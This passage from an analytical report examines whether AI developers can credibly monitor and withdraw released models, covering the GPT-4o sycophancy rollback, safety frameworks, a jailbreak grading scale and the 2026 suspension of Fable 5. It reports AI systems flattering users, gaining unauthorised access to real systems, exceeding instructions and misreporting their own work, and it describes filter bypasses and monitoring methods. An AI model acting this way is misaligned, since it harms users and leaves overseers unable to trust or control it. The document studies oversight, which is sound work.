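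OpenAI released the update because its numbers were good, even though its testers were uneasy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the company's biggest mistake. The numbers were also weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so the model would be expected to pass even if it had learned to flatter users.

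The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on April 25. Users soon began posting examples, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) includes several. ChatGPT praised a deliberately disgusting business idea. When a user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28 it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

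The episode lasted about five days from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, compared with two months in the worked example. It is good evidence that a developer can find and reverse a conspicuous fault in a hosted model. Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because OpenAI had the old version ready and hardly anyone could have come to depend on a version that was a few days old. Even in five days, many people could have received the faulty version's advice, since ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

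OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking future releases, even if A/B tests looked good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### Why dependence and delusion took months

The sycophancy was visible in a single reply, so even users it did not harm could recognise it, compare it with the previous week's ChatGPT and post a screenshot. Delusion and emotional dependence usually develop over many conversations with one person, and each reply may look merely kind. The person affected is unlikely to press the thumbs-down button and may be delighted with the chatbot, as were some of the users who later protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Much of the early public evidence of these harms came from journalists. By July 2025, a New York Times investigation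 had found several people whose conspiratorial or delusional beliefs ChatGPT had encouraged, in some cases with dangerous results.

In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet included it in its checks before deployment. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

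In October, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some overlap. At the same time, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

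These cases were not rare enough to explain the delay. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 30,000 messages would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. For emotional attachment, at 0.03% of messages, a sample of 10,000 would have given the same chance. A small team could read that many in a few weeks. OpenAI seems instead to have lacked a definition of the harm that reviewers and classifiers could apply, and it now lists defining the problem as the first step of its process.

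Finding such messages doesn't show that the model caused anything, because some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal. To learn whether an update makes things worse, a developer has to compare users who have it with users who don't. Suppose an update raised the weekly share of users with signs of psychosis from 0.07% to 0.077%, or 56,000 more people a week among 800 million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need more than two million users in each group, even with a classifier that never made a mistake, so a small A/B test would almost certainly miss it.

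OpenAI also estimated that its updated model gave unsatisfactory answers 65 to 80% less often in these kinds of conversations. That is a large improvement in the model's answers, but OpenAI would have to follow users over time to find out how much better off they are.

### Gaps in monitoring, and what developers disclose

Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off blocking and the recording of flags. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges.

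Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could use a model to search them afterwards. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar faults it didn't know about.

Two further cases come from developers' tests of their own models, where monitoring ought to be easier than in public use. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests. In a letter to Amodei, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI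 disclosed a similar failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first automated search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

OpenAI's failure had a different cause. According to Casar's account of the company's report, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication by the models in late May, but nobody reported how significant it was, so the detection lag continued. An outside review by METR, published in October 2026, also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

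In the worked example, if credibility is 0.9 and the lag is three months, the developer would have only about a week to withdraw the model before early release lost its advantage over testing.

Developers now publish a fair amount about what their monitoring catches. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about one in ten of those appealed. This suggests that false alarms are common enough to matter, but their overall rate is unknown because most banned users never appealed. Anthropic also publishes case studies of misuse. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026) describes a pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Anthropic also agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents in its security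 tests.

Case studies and counts of bans do not show which harms a developer missed or how long it took to find the others, and a monitoring promise depends on both. A developer could measure both by having outsiders plant known examples of harm in its traffic without warning the monitoring team. If outsiders planted 100 examples and the team found them all, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3% of similar harms, and it would know how long each example took to find.

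## How the developer decides to withdraw, and what it stands to lose

When a developer discovers that a released model is doing harm, someone has to decide whether the harm is bad enough to withdraw it. Setting the conditions for withdrawal before release would make that decision quicker and let outsiders see whether the developer had kept its promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published few such conditions. They leave most of the decision to senior staff, whose company will usually lose money if they withdraw the model.

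### Triggers in the published policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is much stricter before release than after it. If a model's abilities in biology, chemistry or hacking pass a threshold called High, OpenAI can't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI later finds reasonable evidence that the safeguards aren't working, it promises to check that evidence and review whether they are sufficient. It doesn't promise to restrict the model during the review, or to withdraw it if the safeguards prove insufficient.

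OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and appoints the members of the internal advisory group. The group aims to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and it can't block a decision by withholding its advice. Only the board can reverse the final decision.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. It covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. When staff learn of a possible incident, they rate its severity, investigate the cause and, "if necessary", act to contain it. OpenAI also records why it considers each model's remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If OpenAI published those conditions with each model, they would come close to a list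 of triggers. Under the framework, meeting one currently leads to a new risk assessment and, for models covered by European law, an updated report.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and explains why it still offers them. If part of the explanation is that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the report. Anthropic has also committed to keep its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even those commitments.

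The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on a *safety case*, a written argument that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept this argument before a model with dangerous capabilities becomes generally available. The company reviews the argument after release as necessary but does not specify any finding that would automatically lead to withdrawal.

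Thresholds affect what developers do before release. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds for hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

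Reaching the threshold slowed OpenAI down, but OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it and decided when the safeguards were good enough to continue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 version of the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

There is a reasonable case for leaving room for judgment. Anthropic (2026) found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. Automatic withdrawal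 based on tests like these could remove many safe models from the market. This is a stronger argument against making withdrawal automatic and permanent than against automatic short pauses.

### Grading a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to bypass its safeguards. After Claude Fable 5 returned to service in 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four questions:

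1. How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
2. On how many kinds of target or task does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker find it?

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0, regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, the four scores together give a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak has exposed a serious flaw in widely used software. Not allowing graders to lower the level makes it harder for a company to avoid an inconvenient grade, although the company could still give low scores in the first place.

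Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been severe, but today it would get CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw. By the same logic, a jailbreak's grade falls when rivals release models that can do the same thing without a jailbreak. This makes sense for a single developer, since withdrawing its model would then protect people less. But if every developer reasons this way, the combined danger from their models could keep growing without any one model reaching its trigger for withdrawal.

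OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* raises a similar problem. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic presents its scale mainly as a common vocabulary for developers and governments. In a monitoring promise, each level would also need a response and a deadline. A developer might adopt something like this invented schedule:

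| Level | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 (low) | Fix the problem in the next planned update | 30 days |
| CJS-2 (medium) | Fix it separately and search stored conversations for earlier use | 7 days |
| CJS-3 (high) | Limit cybersecurity requests to verified customers | 24 hours |
| CJS-4 (critical) | Suspend the model until a fix passes outside tests | 2 hours |

The developer could still misgrade a jailbreak, but its critics would have a specific grade to dispute. The milder responses also give whoever is in charge options between shutting the model down and doing nothing.

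### What the developer weighs

A developer may ignore even a clear trigger if withdrawal is too expensive. If it cares only about money, it will withdraw a harmful model when

W < p × F + L

The developer loses W if it withdraws the model. If it leaves the model in use, there is a chance p that someone finds out it broke its promise, and it then pays a penalty F. It also loses L, which covers all its other losses, such as compensation to victims and the business of customers who hear about the harm.

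A vague trigger lowers p, because it makes a broken promise hard to prove. Failing to investigate also lowers p, because the developer can say that it never confirmed the harm. Real companies have staff who care about more than money, and the condition shows how much those staff would be asking their employer to give up.

W includes lost sales, refunds, claims for breach of contract and customers who leave for a rival and don't come back. It may also include a fall in the company's value. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected public share sales. Investors pay for years of expected income, so a withdrawal that cast doubt on that income could cost a company's owners much more than the sales lost directly.

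W usually grows as more customers adopt the model. Suppose a model gains 10,000 business customers a month for a year, then keeps all 120,000 until it becomes obsolete after 24 months. Each brings the developer a profit of $100 a month. If the developer withdraws the model, half the customers move to the developer's older model and half leave for a rival, so the developer loses an average of $50 a month per customer until the model would have become obsolete. There is a 40% chance that someone discovers a broken promise, and the penalty if they do is $100 million, so the expected penalty is $40 million. For now, L is zero.

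| Month when the developer finds the harm | Customers | Cost of withdrawal (W) | Does it withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | $22 million | Yes |
| 6 | 60,000 | $54 million | No |
| 12 | 120,000 | $72 million | No |
| 18 | 120,000 | $36 million | Yes |
| 23 | 120,000 | $6 million | Yes |

The developer would break its promise from month 4 until shortly after month 17. It would keep the promise near the end only because the model has little time left to earn money, and by then most of the harm has happened.

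The credibility of a promise to withdraw depends partly on how quickly monitoring detects harm. The same developer would withdraw if it found the harm in month 2 but not if it found it in month 6, because by then it would have gained customers it was unwilling to lose.

This example assumes that future customers can still buy the developer's next model. If the developer would also lose half of them, withdrawal would cost $108 million on the first day, and the promise would be worthless from the start. A developer that expects enormous sales is in roughly this position.

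The developer would keep its promise throughout if a regulator raised the penalty above $180 million, or if someone raised the chance of discovery above 72%. Both thresholds would be higher if the model proved more popular than expected. Compensation for harm adjusts by itself, provided that the harm grows with the number of users. If the developer expected to pay $25 per customer in compensation for each further month of use, L would be $36 million in month 12. Adding the expected penalty brings the total to $76 million, which is more than the $72 million cost of withdrawal.

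### Why a sincere promise can fail later

At launch, the developer in the example may sincerely intend to withdraw a harmful model, then find six months later that it no longer wants to. Economists call this *time inconsistency*. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper about economic policy.

In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams and levees there. If people believe it, they build elsewhere. But once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting them is worth the money, and the government builds the dams and levees. People who foresee this build on the plain despite the announcement. The government may make a sensible decision each time and still end up with houses on the plain.

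A developer's promise to monitor a model and withdraw it if necessary has the same weakness as a government's promise not to protect houses built on a flood plain. Customers who expect the developer to give in have less reason to keep a backup. Without backups, withdrawal is more expensive, so the developer is more likely to give in. Unlike the government, the developer also has a motive to let this happen, because it earns money from every customer who comes to depend on the model.

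Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should bind themselves to rules that are slow and difficult to change. For example, they suggested that new rules for economic policy might take effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite a rule to escape its immediate consequences.

### Money already spent

W covers only future losses. It leaves out the cost of training the model, which is a *sunk cost* because the developer can't recover that money whatever it does next. Suppose one developer spent $50 million on training and another spent $1 billion, and withdrawal would cost each $72 million in future profit. If they face the same penalties, they should make the same decision. Past spending can still affect W indirectly. A company that borrowed to pay for training may go bankrupt without the model's income, and that future loss belongs in W.

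People often let sunk costs influence them anyway. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked 48 people to imagine running a company that had nearly finished developing an aircraft invisible to radar. The company had spent 90% of the project's $10 million budget when a competitor brought out a better aircraft. Forty-one chose to spend the rest. When Arkes and Blumer asked 60 other people whether to spend $1 million on such an aircraft, without mentioning any earlier investment, only 10 said yes.

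Arkes and Blumer also tested real behaviour by randomly giving some of 60 theatre season-ticket buyers a discount of $2 or $7 on the $15 price. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. In the second half there was no clear difference, so the effect seems to have faded.

Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) is closer to a decision about withdrawal, because it tested whether people give more money to a failing choice when they made it themselves. Staw had 240 business students play a financial executive with $10 million in research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. Half of them chose the division themselves, and the rest were told that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and told others that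 it had done badly. All of them then split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division received an average of between $8 million and $9.5 million.

Later research mostly supports these findings but suggests that the effect is often small. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples to imagine having a ticket to a football match on a freezing day. Those who imagined having paid for it were more willing to go than those who imagined getting it free, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A 2012 review by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people tended to persist more when they had already invested more and when they had made the original decision themselves. But in *Can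 Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold water disinfectant to households in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found that families who had paid more were no more likely to use it.

None of these experiments involved executives with billions of dollars at stake. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (1997), by Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, came closer by studying 132 Californian banks over nine years. After their senior managers changed, banks were more likely to admit that loans had gone bad. The old managers may have been defending their own decisions, but new managers also have a motive to blame losses on their predecessors. Either way, the person who approved a model's release is probably the wrong person to decide on its withdrawal. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their delegate can make both decisions, but giving the withdrawal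 decision to somebody else would have few drawbacks.

### Anthropic's revised promise

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework for its most advanced models, in September 2023. It promised to pause development and deployment if a model reached the next level of dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the framework, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned stricter ones, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

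Anthropic said it restructured the policy mainly because the thresholds were ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and it could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also describe the argument that if Anthropic paused by itself, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Another argument they describe is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

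Both arguments fit the incentive condition. A developer loses more by pausing if its rivals continue, because its customers can switch to them. And if the developer would lose enough when a trigger is met, the person who measures it has a reason to produce a low measurement.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It promised outside reviews of the reports in some circumstances. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

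Critics complained that Anthropic had made the commitment look more binding than it was. The policy had always included exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second also let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making a commitment it could not later escape. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

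It is therefore hard to show that Anthropic broke the letter of its promise. But people had relied on the impression the promise gave, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting that impression. They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest change to a commitment it would not have followed. Their main worry was that the revision weakened a deterrent. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have visibly breached the old promise, which would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but justifies going ahead, so the revision made F smaller in the incentive condition.

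In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 as of July 8) that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that year, it delayed training its next model and halted the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic could therefore still pause after dropping the commitment, but nobody could count on it to do so in advance. The public needs to be able to count on the promise if it is to accept an earlier release in exchange.

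Revising a promise to monitor is a bigger problem than revising a promise to pause. Anthropic changed its rules mainly for models it had not yet built, whereas a developer that weakens its monitoring promise after a release has already benefited from releasing the model earlier. One solution would be to keep each model under the policy in force on its release date until the developer retires it. The developer could still change its policy for future models at any time. Kydland and Prescott's idea of a delay before new rules take effect would also work, and the delay could be much shorter than two years because few models stay in demand that long.

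### A model OpenAI cancelled before release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but less safe than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

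OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice by heeding its researchers' concerns, since it had already paid to train the model and had a launch date in mind. In April 2025, it had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI had become more willing to act on a warning before release.

They show much less about what OpenAI would do after a release. Nobody outside the company had come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI had no customers to move, no refunds to pay and no contracts to break. GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks old, remained available. OpenAI gave up only the extra income that a somewhat better model would have earned until the next one was ready. This matches month 0 in the invented example, when the developer has no customers to lose.

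Releasing the model would also have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation that week. Beaumont reported that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. L was therefore high while W was low, and almost any developer would have had good reason to hold back. The decision would have been harder if OpenAI had discovered the same two faults six months after release, when the model was earning much of the company's income and no replacement was ready.

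## How a released model is switched off

A developer responding to a harm it has found can do anything from closing one account to ending everyone's access. It loses less by taking the milder measures, so it should be readier to use them, but each requires something it may lack, such as knowledge of who its users are. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to fully withdraw a model that had just gone on general sale.

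### From closing an account to full withdrawal

If only a few people are misusing a model, the developer can close their accounts. But a banned user may open another account under a different name, and when people use the model through a customer's product, the developer may see only the customer, not the person typing. The developer can instead restrict access to users on an approved list, called an *allowlist*. Anthropic did this with its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic removed one telecommunications company from the list at the government's request. People who aren't on an allowlist may still get access. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) mentions that in April outsiders reached the restricted model using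 information from a data breach.

A developer can restrict a model for all users by capping the number of requests per hour, shortening the text it can take in at once or disconnecting it from the web and other tools. These measures need little more than a change of settings. A cap on requests slows harms that depend on volume, such as a flood of propaganda, but it doesn't prevent a harm that needs only one answer. Attackers can also avoid the cap by spreading their requests over many accounts, so it mostly hurts honest customers with heavy workloads.

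A new filter is more precise but takes longer to prepare. The developer has to define what to block, train a classifier on examples and check that harmless requests still get through. A developer in a hurry can start with a filter that blocks far too much. Anthropic did so for biology when it launched Fable 5, because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. Fable 5.1, which followed in September, interfered with 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A crude filter can therefore justify an earlier release by itself, because people with innocent questions about biology are inconvenienced for a few months while everybody else gets the model sooner.

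Filters work better when combined with other measures. Suppose each attempt to get round a filter has an independent 1% chance of success. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 5% until the attacker opens another account.

A developer can send risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Fable 5 has done this from the start, using Claude Opus 4.8 and notifying users when it happens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes how the method works on a later model, Claude Opus 5. A small program monitors the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each request. If they look suspicious, a second model checks the request and the answer, and Opus 4.8 takes over if necessary. Anything the model reads can trigger this, including files and search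 results. False alarms do less damage than they would with refusals because the user still gets an answer. But the developer needs a useful model that is too weak to be dangerous, and anything harmful that the weaker model can do remains available.

To roll back a model, a developer needs an earlier version without the fault and enough computers to run it for everyone. OpenAI had both when it reversed the GPT-4o update, and the rollback still took about a day. If nobody knows which version introduced a fault, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer may have to withdraw several versions.

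Full withdrawal requires control of every place where the model runs, including the data centres of cloud companies that sell access to it. The weights still exist after withdrawal, so someone could steal them. O'Brien and colleagues list more drastic steps, such as cutting power to the machines, destroying the weights or forbidding any new release until independent reviewers approve it. Destroying the weights would also prevent researchers from finding out what went wrong.

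The developer also has to decide who or what can start each measure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic filters for the most dangerous text, since nobody can take it back once a user has it. For decisions that need judgment, they point to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production, and to Amazon, whose customer-service staff can take a defective product off sale. An AI developer could similarly let anyone on its monitoring team restrict a model for a few hours while senior staff decide what to do.

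### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending software.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models, told Anthropic about the bypass. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that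 at least five other companies also contacted officials.

The two sides describe the next morning differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down.

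At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

The order did not apply to American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A developer that knew its users' nationalities could have complied by cutting off only the users the order covered.

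The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded when his access ended by running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply arrived just before 9:58 p.m., and at 9:59 the script received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 instead. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order reached Anthropic. Talks may have taken up much of that time, since Amodei and his colleagues were still arguing their case to officials after learning that the controls were coming. Anthropic also had to involve its cloud partners. In a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon's cloud service announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

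### The dispute over the bypass

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Officials did not see rival models as a comparable threat because they considered Mythos more capable.

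David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the government had then acted reluctantly. He argued that Anthropic had asked for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way past the safeguards minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

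Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) set out its objections the same evening. According to the company, the government had given it only verbal evidence, and the demonstration it reviewed uncovered a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without any bypass. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards before launch, and none had found a *universal jailbreak*, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet block every narrow jailbreak, and argued that if a single one were enough to force a recall, no company could release a new advanced model. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

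A source close to Anthropic also told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). The public record doesn't show whether that source or Sacks is right.

Later tests support Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies could identify the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter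 asking the government to lift the restrictions.

However, Anthropic ran those tests itself, and they measure only what this bypass had revealed. Officials also had to consider what someone might do with a better bypass. In the earlier worked example, where a sound model produces 10 in benefits a month and a harmful one does 100 in damage, pausing is better than continued use if the chance that the model is harmful exceeds one in eleven. With stakes like those, officials could reasonably ask for a short pause on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic could reply that the relevant question was whether Fable 5 would add to the danger from models already on the market, and that the chance of this was close to zero. The argument for a pause also assumes that it will end promptly if the evidence proves weak.

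### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. Both models were still offline on the evening of June 18.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on an approved list (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026) and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, therefore came back first, apparently because the government knew exactly who would be using it.

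The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers of the big cloud companies got it back soon after. The model had been unavailable for more than 18 days, about five times as long as it had been on sale.

The model came back with a new filter that Anthropic had trained with the government's help. In over 99% of cases, the filter blocks the bypass that Amazon reported. It also interrupts more harmless programming work, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users within days. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same weaknesses. If so, the filter did little to keep those weaknesses from attackers. Neither side explained exactly which changes or assurances had persuaded the government.

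Anthropic also made new commitments. Before it releases a model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers earlier access to the model and its safeguards. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It will work with other developers on a voluntary security standard, including the severity scale for jailbreaks. A new team will watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock, and Anthropic will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms one of the most severe kind.

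### Ability and willingness

The suspension is strong evidence that a developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, even when other companies also sell access to it. It is much weaker evidence that a developer would choose to, because Anthropic acted under a legal order. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. In terms of the incentive condition, the order made the penalty for keeping the model in use very large and almost certain.

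Compliance was also easier than it would have been later. Fable 5 was three days old, so few customers could have come to depend on it, although some businesses had already added it to their products. Opus 4.8 was running and could replace it. A developer whose main model had been on sale for a year might be able to cut access just as fast, but many more customers would have no suitable replacement.

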